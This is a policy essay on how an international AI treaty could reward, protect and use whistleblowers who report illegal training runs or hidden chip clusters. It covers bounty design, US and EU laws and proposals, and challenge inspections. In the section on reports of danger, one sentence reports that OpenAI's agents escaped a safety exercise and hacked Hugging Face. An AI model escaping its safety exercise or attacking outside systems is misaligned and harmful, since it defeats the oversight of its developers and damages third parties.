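Experiments mostly find that financial rewards make people more likely to report wrongdoing. Beri and Baker cite a 2023 review by Wallmeier that reached this conclusion. In one laboratory study, Jeffrey Butler, Danila Serra and Giancarlo Spagnolo gave participants the chance to expose a manager whose rule-breaking benefited their group but harmed others, and rewards increased reporting. However, the sums in laboratory studies are tiny, and participants don't risk their careers by reporting.

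### Whether money displaces conscience

If most whistleblowers act for moral reasons, paying them could backfire. An engineer whose conscience would have led her to report an illegal training run may hesitate if she thinks her colleagues will assume she did it for the money. Economists call this effect "crowding out".

Wallmeier found conflicting evidence on whether rewards weaken people's moral motivation to report. Butler, Serra and Spagnolo saw little sign of this in their experiment. Yuval Feldman and Orly Lobel put hypothetical cases to more than 2,000 employees and found that the effect depended on how serious the misconduct was. The size of the reward mattered a lot for minor violations. When the misconduct shocked people, a reward added little, and a small one could be less effective than none.

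Engineers who believe that superintelligence could kill everyone would be in the second group. A token payment of $50,000 might be the worst choice for them, because it would make them look greedy without replacing their income. Engineers who think the treaty is mistaken would regard an oversized training run as a technical violation, and would need a large reward to report it. A programme can serve both groups by offering large awards and letting people decline them or give the money to charity.

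Pharmaceutical whistleblowers' accounts suggest that financial and moral motives can coexist. Aaron Kesselheim and two colleagues interviewed 26 people who had sued drug companies under the False Claims Act, all of whom stood to gain financially. The interviewees gave integrity, justice and altruism as their three main motives, according to Beri and Baker. People have an obvious reason to describe themselves this way, but the prospect of money had at least not stopped these whistleblowers from coming forward.

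### False tips and late ones

Rewards also attract people with nothing useful to say, and a few who lie. For deterrence, the number of false tips matters less than the chance that one of them gets an innocent company punished. Becker's condition, in which the chance of punishment times the fine has to exceed the gain, assumes that a company that obeys the law pays nothing. If it might be punished anyway with probability e, the condition becomes

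(p − e) × F > G

where p is the chance of punishment for a company that breaks the law. With a $10 billion gain and a 50 percent chance of catching the guilty, the fine had to exceed $20 billion. If the courts also punish 5 percent of innocent companies, it has to exceed $22 billion, and if they punish 25 percent, $40 billion. At that point, obeying the law has lost half its value as protection.

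False convictions over a training run should be rare, because investigators can check a report against chips, power bills and logs. The main burden is the time officials spend sorting tips. The SEC can permanently bar anyone who makes three or more frivolous claims for an award, and it barred five people in 2025. It can do less about people who send a lot of tips. Two people sent more than 14,000 in 2024 and about 12,000 more in 2025.

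A percentage reward can also encourage insiders to wait until the violation is bigger, because the award grows with the fine. The SEC cuts awards for unreasonable delay and did so eight times in 2025. That may be enough to discourage waiting when a fraud lasts three years. But on the MIRI draft's assumptions, 1,000 H100s can reach its limit for new models in under twelve days, so even a short delay could let the training finish before officials arrive.

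Competition among insiders discourages waiting. Suppose nine of the engineer's colleagues also know about the run, each has a 2 percent chance of reporting it in any given week, and only the first report earns an award. If she waits ten weeks, the chance that somebody beats her to it is

1 − 0.98^90 ≈ 84%

In a project with only one other insider, the chance is 18 percent. Rewards for reporting small projects therefore need to shrink with time. For example, a bounty could pay in full for reporting a planned run and lose a tenth of its value each week after training starts. Article X of the MIRI draft already covers reports of planned and attempted violations. A reward set as a percentage of the fine would pay too little for these reports, because stopping a run before it begins usually means a smaller fine.

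### Paying people who took part

The person who knows most about an illegal training run is often one of the people conducting it. Between six and ten of the 30 whistleblowers Beri and Baker studied had taken part in what they exposed. Paying such people seems unjust, and an organiser could start a run, recruit others and then report them for the reward.

The United States does pay insiders who report violations, including some who took part in them. Bradley Birkenfeld, a banker at the Swiss bank UBS, told American officials how the bank helped rich clients hide money from the tax authorities. UBS paid $780 million to settle the case in 2009. Birkenfeld had helped clients himself and went to prison for conspiracy, but in 2012, soon after his release, the Internal Revenue Service paid him $104 million. The investigation probably would not have got far without an insider like him, but his prison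 sentence probably discouraged other bankers from coming forward.

The SEC reduces the awards of people who took part in the misconduct or profited from it, as it did four times in 2025. An AI programme could do the same and exclude anyone who planned the prohibited training run.

Immunity from prosecution may be worth more to a participant than cash. Since 1993 the US Justice Department has offered it to the first member of a price-fixing cartel to confess, if investigators did not already know about the cartel. Nathan Miller, an economist who studied the policy, found that the number of cartels discovered rose at first and then fell below its earlier level, as one would expect if the policy first exposed existing cartels and then discouraged new ones. Immunity can also reward insiders when the penalty, such as prison, produces no money to pay them. The longer the prison sentence they face,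 the more immunity is worth to them. The government pays nothing for it but gives up the chance to convict one of the offenders.

### The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act

The proposal closest to an AI treaty reward concerns smuggled chips. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, by Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner, would pay people who report American export control violations to the Commerce Department. The Senate passed it by unanimous consent on 20 May 2026, but it still needed House approval and the president's signature to become law. wtfvote.us' *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* lists it as "held at the desk" in the House, and Bill Sponsor's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* shows no votes on the House's own version. Either version will lapse if it has not passed both chambers when this Congress ends in January 2027.

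The bill, whose text congress.wiki (2026) reproduces from the Senate's record, borrows heavily from the SEC's whistleblower program. An informant would receive between 10 and 30 percent of the fine collected, without the SEC's $1 million minimum. Foreigners would qualify, which matters because many of the alleged smuggling routes run through Malaysia and Thailand. The department would have 60 days to decide whether a report was credible and would have to open an investigation if it was. Informants would have to submit their information under penalty of perjury to claim an award, and the department could stop taking reports from people who repeatedly sent ones it did not find credible.

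The awards could be large. If an informant's report had led to the $252 million penalty against Applied Materials, the bill would have entitled the informant to between $25 million and $76 million. Awards could be smaller in cases against smugglers who work through front companies. The defendants in the Super Micro case, for example, are individuals, who are unlikely to be able to pay a fine in proportion to the $510 million of servers that allegedly reached China.

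The bill's programme covers information that leads to fines or the forfeiture of property, but its award clauses mention only fines. This gap may be unintentional. Somebody whose tip led police to seize a warehouse full of chips from a gang that could not pay a fine would apparently receive nothing. Congress could fix this by basing awards on the value of forfeited property as well as on fines.

People who took part in the smuggling could also receive large rewards. The bill excludes people who obtained their information by committing a crime, but not those who helped with the smuggling. When the department sets the amount, it must consider how accurate, relevant, timely and useful the information was, but the bill does not list the informant's own guilt as a factor. As written, the bill could give a smuggler who turned in his partners a decent claim to the full 30 percent, though a court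 might read the exclusion more broadly.

The rules for compliance staff would suit a treaty badly. An employee who learns of a violation through compliance checks or internal audits generally cannot claim an award until 120 days after reporting it inside the company, which gives the company time to correct its mistakes. But 100 H100s can reach the MIRI draft's limit for new models in about 116 days. If a compliance officer at a secret project reported a training run internally on the day it began, the run could reach the limit four days before she qualified for an award. The bill makes exceptions if the company is obstructing an investigation or if reporting is necessary to prevent "significant financial harm", and an AI version should add an exception for danger to the public.

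The awards would come from a fund financed by fines in cases that whistleblowers had started. At the end of each year, any money not needed for outstanding awards and running costs would go to the Treasury. The fund could therefore never build up a reserve for the fixed bounties that an AI treaty would probably need.

### Payment across borders

The MIRI draft does not promise whistleblowers money. Article X says that it establishes "protections, incentives, and assistance" for them, but specifies only legal protection, confidential channels and asylum. In their notes on Article IX, Scher and colleagues say that states could offer financial incentives, but in their notes on Article X they warn that this "may be seen as paying citizens to defect on their own countries".

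The seriousness of that worry depends on who pays and who broke the rules. If a Chinese engineer reports a private company to the Chinese authorities and they reward her, it would be hard to call that defection. The same is true of an American engineer who reports an American company to Washington. China already pays for some kinds of tips. In 2017 the city of Beijing offered up to 500,000 yuan, then about $70,000, for information about foreign spies. For violations by private firms, the treaty could require each State Party to pay rewards that meet an agreed minimum on its own territory, without involving foreign governments.

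Paying the engineer is harder if she does not trust her own government to act or to keep her name secret. She might prefer to report to the Coalition Technical Body, the draft's international agency. If that agency also paid her, from a fund both powers contributed to and at rates both had approved, her government would have consented to the payment in advance, though it might still resent it. A payment from the CIA would be far more dangerous, since almost any country would treat it as evidence of spying, and a prosecutor could use it to discredit a truthful report.

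Compensation may be easier for governments to accept than a prize. The treaty could promise to replace only the salary, pension and shares that a whistleblower could prove they had lost. An award equal to the loss breaks even only if payment is certain, so compensation would not tempt anyone who cared only about money. It could be enough for the much larger number who already want to report but cannot afford to. As a precedent for this kind of spending, Scher and colleagues point to the International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994, which gave former Soviet weapons scientists peaceful work so that they would not have to sell their skills. A similar centre for AI researchers whose work the treaty had banned would leave fewer of them tempted to join a secret project, and would give insiders somewhere to go after leaving one.

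## Protecting insiders who report

Legal protection prevents some of the losses that an insider who reports a violation would otherwise need a reward to cover. An engineer who would lose $10 million by reporting, and who has a 20 percent chance of being paid, needs an award of more than $50 million. If the law could reliably save her $8 million of that loss, just over $10 million would be enough. Protection also helps people who will never receive an award, such as an engineer whose honest report turns out to be wrong.

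### What an insider can lose

In 2024 OpenAI asked Daniel Kokotajlo, a departing researcher, to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. He refused, although he stood to lose nearly $2 million in equity he had already earned. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts that OpenAI backed down after press coverage and that the law had offered him little help. In June 2024 he and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter. They complained that confidentiality agreements kept them quiet, and that whistleblower laws protect reports of illegal acts, while many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

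The most developed American proposal is the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), a bill by U.S. Senator Chuck Grassley of Iowa. It would address some of an insider's possible losses much better than others.

| Possible loss | What would help | In Grassley's bill? |
|---|---|---|
| Job | Reinstatement and back pay | Yes, with double back pay |
| Future work in the industry | A ban on blacklisting | Yes |
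| Equity | Restoring it or paying its value | Not explicitly |
| Right to stay in the country | A work permit and no deportation during the case | No |
| Lawsuit for breaking a confidentiality agreement | Making the agreement unenforceable | Yes, for reports to approved recipients |
| Lawsuit or prosecution for revealing secrets | Immunity for confidential reports | No |

Equity is probably the most important gap. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, cite self-reported figures that put an Anthropic engineer's median pay at about $557,000 a year, 44 to 57 percent of it in equity. If "back pay" means only cash, an engineer who spent a year out of work would receive doubled back pay of between $480,000 and $620,000, about what she would have earned anyway. If it includes equity, she would receive $1.1 million. Neither sum necessarily covers the rise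 in value of her unvested shares from earlier years, which could be most of her wealth. Courts disagree about whether such shares count, so Gitau and colleagues want the bill to name equity.

A foreign engineer on an H-1B work visa who loses her job usually has up to 60 days to find another sponsor or leave the United States. Under Grassley's bill, she must first complain to the Labor Department and can sue only if the department has not decided within 180 days. So she might have to leave four months before she could sue. Gitau and colleagues propose a work permit and a halt to deportation for up to two years, renewable while her complaint is pending.

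Even a well-protected employee has to connect her dismissal to her report. Sayidali and colleagues describe a safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies, and outsiders cannot easily tell who is right. Under the bill, a whistleblower would have to show only that her report contributed to the dismissal. The company would then need clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. The Supreme Court confirmed in *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024) that a whistleblower under a similar financial law does not have to prove that her employer meant to retaliate. Gitau and colleagues would go further by presuming retaliation whenever an employer acts against an employee within 90 days of her report, unless the employer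 can prove otherwise.

The bill borrows its procedures from an aviation law passed in 2000. Under them, the Labor Department could order a company to take an employee back while the company was still contesting the case, which partly answers Gitau and colleagues' objection that relief comes too late. But the aviation law allows only 90 days to file a complaint. The bill's own limit of up to six years applies to the later lawsuit, so an engineer who relied on it could miss the 90-day deadline and lose her case.

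### Reports of illegal acts and reports of danger

Congress has usually protected private employees one industry at a time. Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* lists earlier laws for nuclear energy and airlines, among others. These laws mostly protect reports of particular kinds of violation. Federal employees have broader protection, which since 1978 has also covered reports of a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, even if nobody has broken a law.

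Grassley's bill would extend this second kind of protection to AI companies. LawAI, a research institute, considers this the bill's most important feature. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a safety exercise and hacked Hugging Face. Sayidali and colleagues say it is unclear whether any current law would have protected an OpenAI employee who had foreseen this and warned the government.

The bill protects an employee who reports a danger only if the report concerns the company's "failure to appropriately respond" to it. Gitau and colleagues object that no other federal whistleblower law has this condition, and that a company could defend itself by pointing to any response, however superficial. This is a fair criticism of the drafting, but they probably overstate the employee's burden when they say she would have to establish both the danger and the failure. The bill protects anyone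 who reasonably believes that a violation occurred, so she would not have to prove either. Removing the phrase would still be simpler.

A danger test also leaves a lot to the judge. Teresa Chambers, chief of the United States Park Police, lost her job after telling *The Washington Post* in 2003 that staff shortages were making Washington's parks and parkways less safe. A federal appeals court held in 2010 that judges should consider how likely the harm is, how soon it might happen and how serious it would be. Chambers got her job back in 2011, more than six years after her dismissal. The harm feared from superintelligence is easily serious enough, but experts disagree about how likely it is and how soon it might happen, so an engineer could not be sure a court would accept her fears as specific enough.

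A treaty offence would mostly remove this uncertainty. If Congress made unlicensed training above 10^24 FLOP a crime, an engineer would need only a reasonable belief that a run had exceeded the limit, which she could support with chip counts and dates. Several existing laws would then help her. California's general whistleblower statute protects employees who report violations of federal law. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act makes it a crime, punishable by up to ten years in prison, to retaliate against someone who gives the police truthful information about a federal offence.

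The danger test would still matter for work the treaty did not ban, such as a small training run that used a much better method. It would also matter in a country that had joined the treaty but had not yet made banned training a crime.

### Who has protection now

Grassley introduced his bill in May 2025 with five co-sponsors from both parties. *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, published by his office, quotes supporters who argue that insiders have often warned of a technology's risks before regulators did. But as of June 2026, Legisletter's *S. 1792* showed no Senate action on the bill since its referral to committee in May 2025.

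In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons filed a nearly identical version of Grassley's bill as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. The Congressional Record (2026) describes amendments filed that month as "ordered to lie on the table", which means that senators can call them up later, not that they were rejected. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that by mid-October the full House had passed the defence bill, but it had only got through committee in the Senate. Grassley's bill and the amendment will both lapse in early January 2027 if Congress has not passed them.

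A third federal proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June. It has a section against retaliation, though Sayidali and colleagues still consider Grassley's bill the strongest proposal. The draft could also remove some existing protections. Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) reports that it would override state laws on AI model development for three years, including the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. The California law includes the state's protections for AI safety staff. General state employment laws would probably remain in force.

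California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives special protection only to employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An ordinary engineer who noticed an illegal run would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower statute. Safety staff can report violations of SB 53, or a danger that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. An employee who wins a retaliation case can recover her legal fees, and a court can order the company to stop retaliating while the case continues. But SB 53's compute threshold is so high that a company could secretly break the MIRI draft's training limit and still fall outside the law.

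New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, does less for insiders. The amended text from the New York State Senate has no section on employee protection. Members of the public can report a critical safety incident to a new state office, which must review reports from developers but "may" choose whether to review those from the public. New York's general labour law makes up for much of this. Since 2022 it has protected employees and contractors who report a substantial and specific danger. But it usually requires them to try telling a supervisor before they go to the authorities, which in a secret project would warn the people who could destroy the evidence. The law makes exceptions, including for employees who reasonably fear that evidence would be destroyed, but an employee might not know about them.

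The European Union has the broadest protection already in force. Since August 2026 its 2019 whistleblower directive has applied to reports of AI Act violations. The directive covers contractors, suppliers' staff, shareholders and job applicants as well as employees, and it protects colleagues and relatives whom an employer might punish in their place. A company that dismisses a whistleblower has to prove that it had another good reason. An insider can also go public if the authorities fail to act, usually within three months, or if the danger is imminent. But the directive protects only reports about violations of EU laws on a set list, so European legislators would have to add any new law that carried out an AI treaty.

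| Law or proposal | Who has protection | What they can report | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grassley's bill | Current and former employees and independent contractors | Violations of federal law; mishandled dangers; weak security | Managers, regulators, police, Congress |
| SB 53 (California) | Employees responsible for critical safety risks | Violations of SB 53; catastrophic dangers | Managers, state attorney general, federal authorities |
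| General labour law (New York) | Current and former employees and contractors | Violations of any law; substantial and specific dangers | Supervisors, then public bodies |
| Whistleblower directive (EU) | Workers, suppliers' staff, shareholders, applicants, some relatives and colleagues | Violations of the AI Act and other listed laws | Company, authorities, sometimes the public |
| MIRI draft, Article X(2) | Anyone with material information, and their family and close associates | Actual, attempted or planned violations; other serious risks of extinction | The coalition or any State Party |

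The American texts have two gaps that would matter especially under a treaty. Grassley's bill does not protect someone who reports to an international agency, so a law implementing the treaty would have to add the agency to the list of approved recipients. The bill also protects workers only from retaliation by whoever pays them. Gitau and colleagues point out that researchers at independent testing organisations often examine a company's models without being paid by it. If one of them reported the company and it cut off her access to its models, she would have no claim against it. A visiting technician from a chip supplier who reported a hidden cluster could be in the same position.

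Narrow definitions have undermined whistleblower protection before. Gitau and colleagues report that the Labor Department dismissed over 1,000 of the first 1,600 whistleblower cases under Sarbanes-Oxley, many because the employees worked for private subsidiaries of public companies. Congress extended the law to subsidiaries in 2010, and in 2014 the Supreme Court ruled that it also covers employees of a public company's contractors.

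### Confidentiality agreements, trade secrets and classified work

Grassley's bill does not protect public statements, so it would not have given Kokotajlo the freedom he wanted to criticise OpenAI in public. If the company had cancelled his equity because he had reported a serious danger to Congress, the bill would have given him a claim that no contract could take away. Gitau and colleagues recommend protecting public statements when official channels have failed or would be futile, or when the danger is imminent, but they would exclude classified information. They say no American law currently gives private employees this protection.

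A confidentiality agreement can also silence people even when it is unenforceable, because employees may not know that or may not want to test it in court. The SEC therefore forbids companies to impede anyone from contacting it. In 2023 the investment firm D. E. Shaw paid a $10 million penalty under this rule. The firm had required about 400 departing employees to declare, as a condition of receiving deferred pay, that they had not complained to any government agency. OpenAI gave Kokotajlo a similar choice. Gitau and colleagues want the SEC's rule to apply to AI companies too.

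Trade secrets need separate treatment because a company can sue over them even without a contract. Since 2016, federal law has given people immunity if they reveal a trade secret in confidence to an American official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. This would protect an engineer who told the FBI about an illegal training run, but it might not protect one who reported a dangerous but lawful project or who went to an international agency. Grassley's bill does not extend the immunity, so Congress should extend it when it implements the treaty.

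Insiders on classified projects are even harder to protect. Grassley's bill protects only a "lawful act", which probably excludes giving classified information to someone not authorized to receive it. The European directive leaves the protection of classified information to other laws. An engineer on a secret military project would have to report through channels approved by her own government, which could prosecute her if she went outside them.

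### Article X(2) of the MIRI draft agreement

Article X(2) would protect more people than any of these laws. Scher and colleagues included it partly because neither the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty nor the inspection system that supports it protects an informant from her own government. The draft covers public officials, suppliers and researchers as well as employees, and it requires each State Party to prevent retaliation ranging from demotion to visa cancellation and imprisonment.

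Article X(2) covers family members and close associates if they helped with the report or are at risk because of it. This coverage is valuable because a government or company that cannot reach the whistleblower may punish her family. Grassley's bill does not mention relatives, although the US Supreme Court ruled in 2011 that an employer cannot dismiss a worker to punish his fiancée for complaining of discrimination.

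Two details of the treaty could exclude people who deserve protection. First, it requires whistleblowers to act "in good faith", which an employer could use to attack their motives. Many of the whistleblowers Beri and Baker studied had a grudge, and a resentful engineer may still be telling the truth. The European directive has a better test, which requires only that the person had reasonable grounds to believe the information was true. Second, Article X(2) covers reports to the coalition or a State Party but not to an employer. Insiders often go to a manager first, so a company could dismiss an engineer for doing so before the treaty protected her.

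The draft voids any contract term that would limit a protected report, including confidentiality and non-disparagement agreements. This applies only to reports made to the coalition or a State Party, so it would not have freed Kokotajlo to speak to the press. The draft also sets no penalty for companies that keep using such terms to frighten their staff.

Under the draft, retaliation is a violation of the treaty. If the Executive Council found that a country had mistreated a whistleblower, it could demand more monitoring, make the country give up AI hardware or call for sanctions. A government would therefore have a strong reason to stop its companies from punishing whistleblowers. But the draft does not distinguish between a government that jails a whistleblower and a manager who denies one a promotion. Under a more proportionate rule, a country would violate the treaty only if its government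 retaliated or failed to provide a remedy within a fixed period.

These measures also do not directly help the victim. Article X(2) does not mention reinstatement, back pay or legal fees, so she would need a national law like Grassley's to recover her losses. A treaty could set a minimum standard for such laws, including compensation for lost equity.

The draft's provisions on whistleblowers' identities also conflict. One paragraph allows the Coalition Technical Body, the treaty's agency, to reveal a whistleblower's identity only when strictly necessary, but another requires it to give the American and Chinese governments all the information it receives. If a Chinese engineer reported a secret Chinese project, the agency could have to pass her name to Beijing. The draft should state that the rule on identities takes priority.

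Article X(2) obliges States Parties to offer asylum or humanitarian protection to insiders who cannot safely stay at home, provide them with travel documents and coordinate secure transit. The travel provisions may matter most, because the 1951 Refugee Convention protects only people who are outside their country. The Convention also requires a well-founded fear of persecution on particular grounds, such as political opinion, and a government could argue that it was merely prosecuting someone for revealing secrets. Scher and colleagues accept that States Parties may need to amend or supplement the Convention.

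The United States has two precedents for admitting AI whistleblowers from abroad. A 1949 law let the government admit up to 100 defectors a year, with their immediate families, for reasons of national security or intelligence. A 1992 law provided up to 750 visas for scientists from the former Soviet Union. Even 100 places a year would probably be enough for AI whistleblowers, since the leading companies have only around 5,000 technical staff.

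Granting asylum can strain diplomatic relations, however. If a leading Chinese researcher reported a violation and moved to California, the Chinese government would suspect that the US government had recruited her for her skills. Asylum in a country with little AI industry would be less provocative. Some people might also file false reports in order to emigrate. Investigators could check the evidence while the applicant waited somewhere safe, before any country granted permanent residence.

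### Whether protection increases reporting

The evidence that protection leads to more reports is weaker than the evidence that rewards do. In surveys of American federal employees, the share of witnesses to wrongdoing who reported it rose from about 30 percent in 1983 to about 50 percent in 1992, three years after Congress strengthened their protection in the Whistleblower Protection Act. That rise is consistent with an effect, but other things changed over those years, and reported retaliation also rose, from about 24 percent of those who came forward to about 37 percent.

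Dyck, Morse and Zingales found that employees did not reveal a larger share of corporate frauds after Sarbanes-Oxley's whistleblower protections took effect in 2002. One likely reason is that the protections seldom worked, and an insider who took legal advice would have learned that she would probably lose. The legal scholar Richard Moberly found that in the law's first three years, employees won only 3.6 percent of initial Labor Department decisions and 6.5 percent of appeals to its judges.

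More direct evidence comes from unemployment insurance, which reduces the income workers lose if they are fired. Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos compared American states that raised these benefits at different times and found that higher benefits led to more complaints about workplace safety. This suggests that people report more when reporting is less risky. It also favours quick and certain support, such as paying a whistleblower's salary and legal fees while her case is pending, over a larger sum that she might win years later. Unemployment benefits are far smaller than an AI engineer's pay, so the effect would probably differ in size.

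### Leaks and bad-faith claims

Employers worry that whistleblower protection will excuse leaks. In April 2024 OpenAI dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner for allegedly leaking information. He said the document in question contained nothing sensitive, and that he had earlier angered managers by warning the board about weak security. OpenAI denied that it dismissed him for the warning. Companies need to be able to dismiss people who leak valuable secrets, and courts will sometimes struggle to decide whether a disclosure was a leak or a warning.

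Supporters of Grassley's bill can reply that it protects reports only to managers and American officials, so an employee who sent secrets to a competitor or a journalist would have no defence. This reply is weaker for the MIRI draft, because a report to the coalition may reach a rival government. The best answer is to limit what a whistleblower may hand over. An engineer reporting an illegal run needs to give the location, the dates, the number of chips and perhaps the training logs, but not the model's parameters or source code. A statute could exclude disclosures of parameters and source code from protection unless an investigator asked for them.

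The other common worry is that an underperforming employee who expects to be dismissed will invent a report to save his job. A 2020 laboratory experiment by Lydia Mechtenberg, Gerd Muehlheusser and Andreas Roider provides some evidence for this. Protecting people on the basis of their stated belief increased both truthful and false reports, and the participants who played prosecutors responded by taking reports less seriously. The proposed 90-day presumption of retaliation would make a false report more attractive, because the employer would then have to justify the dismissal.

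A company that had documented the employee's poor work before he reported could usually overcome the presumption. Grassley's bill also requires a reasonable belief, which excludes anyone who invents a violation. The European directive requires countries to penalise people who knowingly report false information. Such penalties should apply only to deliberate lies. An engineer who sees 5,000 chips running at night cannot always tell whether her company has a licence, and she will keep quiet if she could be punished for an honest mistake.

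## From an insider's report to an inspection

Suppose a technician in Nevada learns that her employer has put 5,000 H100s in a warehouse without declaring them. If American law makes hidden clusters a crime, her quickest option is to tell the FBI, which can get a warrant and enter the warehouse the same day without involving a foreign government. But if she suspects that officials in Washington know about the warehouse and approve of it, she has to reach the Coalition Technical Body, the agency that the MIRI draft agreement would create, and hope that it can get inspectors into a building on her own government's territory.

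### Reaching the inspectors

An encrypted website would be safe enough for many insiders, but not for someone whose employer films her desk or has tampered with her computer. Baker and colleagues therefore propose in-person meetings. Employers would have to send relevant staff at regular intervals to a nearby building guarded by the verifying side. Every visit would last the same amount of time, so that a longer visit would not reveal who had made a report.

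These interviews would take little time at a small company. If 200 employees each came for half an hour every three months, the interviews would take 400 hours a year, or ten weeks' work for one interviewer. The chip manufacturer TSMC has around 100,000 employees and would need more than a hundred full-time interviewers, so Baker and colleagues propose mostly inviting the staff most likely to know something. An employer could respond by leaving the people who know most off the list, or by sending impostors, though each impostor would be another witness to the deception. Interviewers could compare the list with publications and social media, and ask interviewees about things that someone in their job should know.

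The visits could help employees recognise a violation they have already seen. Baker and colleagues propose letting them read their employer's declarations about their own work, on a computer whose screen is hidden from both sides' representatives. An engineer who had used 3,000 chips in March would notice if the declaration listed 800.

An undeclared project would not send its staff to interviews, so inspectors would have to find it through people with other employers. A hidden data centre involves many such people. Baker and colleagues list construction crews, maintenance and security staff, and suppliers of chips and energy, as well as the engineers and officials behind the project.

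Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, rate both whistleblower programmes and interviews as highly feasible within a year, while many of the technical methods they review need several years of development. They want the interviews to take place on neutral ground. The MIRI draft is weaker on this point because Article IX allows a researcher's home state to oversee her interview to prevent misconduct. The technician would find it hard to accuse the US government in front of one of its officials. Baker and colleagues propose a better safeguard against interviewers who fish for trade secrets, in which the two sides agree on the permitted questions in advance and employees can tell their employer if an interviewer goes beyond them.

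Researchers disagree about lie detectors. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) suggests funding research into better ones because even a weak signal could prompt further investigation. Baker and colleagues do not recommend this because governments could abuse the technology. Weak signals also produce many false alarms. If 5 of 1,000 researchers were hiding something and a test was right 90 percent of the time, it would flag four or five of them along with about 100 innocent people.

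### Keeping the source secret

Suppose 200 employees visit the interviewers, and inspectors then turn up at the warehouse. If only six of those employees knew about the warehouse, managers have six suspects instead of 200. Managers can therefore work out who made a report even if nobody reveals her name. The agency could disguise its source by also visiting a few randomly chosen sites that week, or by waiting until satellite images gave it another reason to inspect the warehouse.

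The agency must share everything with Washington and Beijing, which makes such precautions difficult. Even if the agency removed the technician's name, Washington would read her description of the warehouse before anyone had voted on an inspection. But neither power would trust an agency that kept secrets from it. A reasonable compromise would be to withhold a report from the accused government until inspectors were ready to leave for the site, and then disclose everything except the source.

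### Checking whether the report is true

The technician's simplest possible mistake is not knowing that her employer's warehouse has been declared. The agency can rule this out within minutes by checking its Article V register of every declared cluster.

If it is not, her report makes other methods of detection much more useful, because analysts can study one address instead of a whole country. With cooling, 5,000 H100s draw roughly 7 megawatts, about as much as 6,000 American homes and far more than an ordinary warehouse. Infrared images, customs data and bank records may then support her report. Wasil and colleagues point out that a violator could avoid detection by building the data centre inside a power station, pumping the heat into a lake or paying through shell companies. A cluster of 100 H100s would not need these measures, since it uses less power than many supermarkets.

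Independent evidence can turn a weak report into a strong one. Suppose, for illustration, that one in ten reports of hidden clusters is true, and that analysts find unexplained power use at half of the sites where the report is true and a tenth of the others. Finding it raises the chance that a report is true from 10 percent to 36 percent. If analysts then find a suspicious shipment of chips, and such shipments are four times as common when the report is true, the chance rises to 69 percent. The draft requires "credible information" for an inspection but does not define the term. Since an unnecessary inspection does much less harm than a missed violation, the standard should probably be well below a 50 percent chance that the report is true.

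Some false reports will be deliberate. A company might want to disrupt a competitor, and an intelligence service might want inspectors to look inside a rival's military base. A violator could even send false reports about its own sites, so that inspectors would be less likely to believe a true one. Paying only for confirmed reports, as Baker and colleagues also suggest, would discourage a person who lies for money, though not an intelligence service.

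The best-known warning is the case of Rafid Ahmed Alwan al-Janabi, an Iraqi asylum seeker in Germany whom American officials called "Curveball". He told German intelligence that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories, and the United States used his claims to justify invading Iraq in 2003. A few weeks before the invasion, United Nations inspectors visited a site he had described and found nothing to support his story, but the invasion went ahead. He admitted in 2011 that he had made it up.

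### The decision to inspect

Any State Party can request a challenge inspection, but Article X(3) of the MIRI draft requires the Executive Council to approve it by consensus. Since the United States and China are initially the Council's only members, either can block any such inspection.

If China requested an inspection of the Nevada warehouse, the United States could refuse, whatever the technician's photographs and invoices showed. It might be hiding a secret project, protecting a lawful military site next door or holding out for a trade concession. China could do the same for a site near Shanghai, and either power could protect a friendly third country from inspection.

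The draft models its inspections on those in the Chemical Weapons Convention, but the Convention has the opposite default. Its challenge inspections go ahead unless three-quarters of the Executive Council's members vote within 12 hours to stop them, and neither the accuser nor the accused can vote. Scher notes that no country has ever requested a challenge inspection, so nobody knows how well one would work against a government with something to hide. Countries may have held back because they feared that inspectors would find nothing, or that the accused country would retaliate by requesting an inspection of them.

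The MIRI draft also allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year in each country, unless the Council agrees to change the number. The 1987 treaty that banned American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles had a similar quota of 20 a year at first. Each side could use its quota at sites on an agreed list without asking the other's permission, so the limit prevented harassment. In the MIRI draft, the veto already prevents harassment, so the limit adds little. It would be better to drop the consensus rule and keep the limit, giving each of the two powers the right to up to 20 inspections a year in the other's territory.

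Scher suggests another solution, in which an international judge approves search warrants for suspected sites. The host country would consent to the judge's appointment in advance, so it could not block a particular warrant later. But it could still reject any judge it thought too independent.

### What inspectors might find

Once the Council calls for an inspection, the accused country has 24 hours to let the inspectors in. Meanwhile, officials from a State Party may watch the site and search people and vehicles as they leave. Both the accused country and the one that requested the inspection must approve the inspectors. The agency keeps lists of approved inspectors for this purpose, and governments should have to object when it draws up the lists. Otherwise, a country could reject one inspector after another while its engineers removed the evidence.

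A day is too short to empty a large site unnoticed. The 5,000 H100s in Nevada would fill 625 servers weighing about 80 tonnes in total. But the staff could erase the training logs and the model much faster. The inspectors could then prove that the company had an undeclared cluster, but perhaps not that it had carried out an illegal run.

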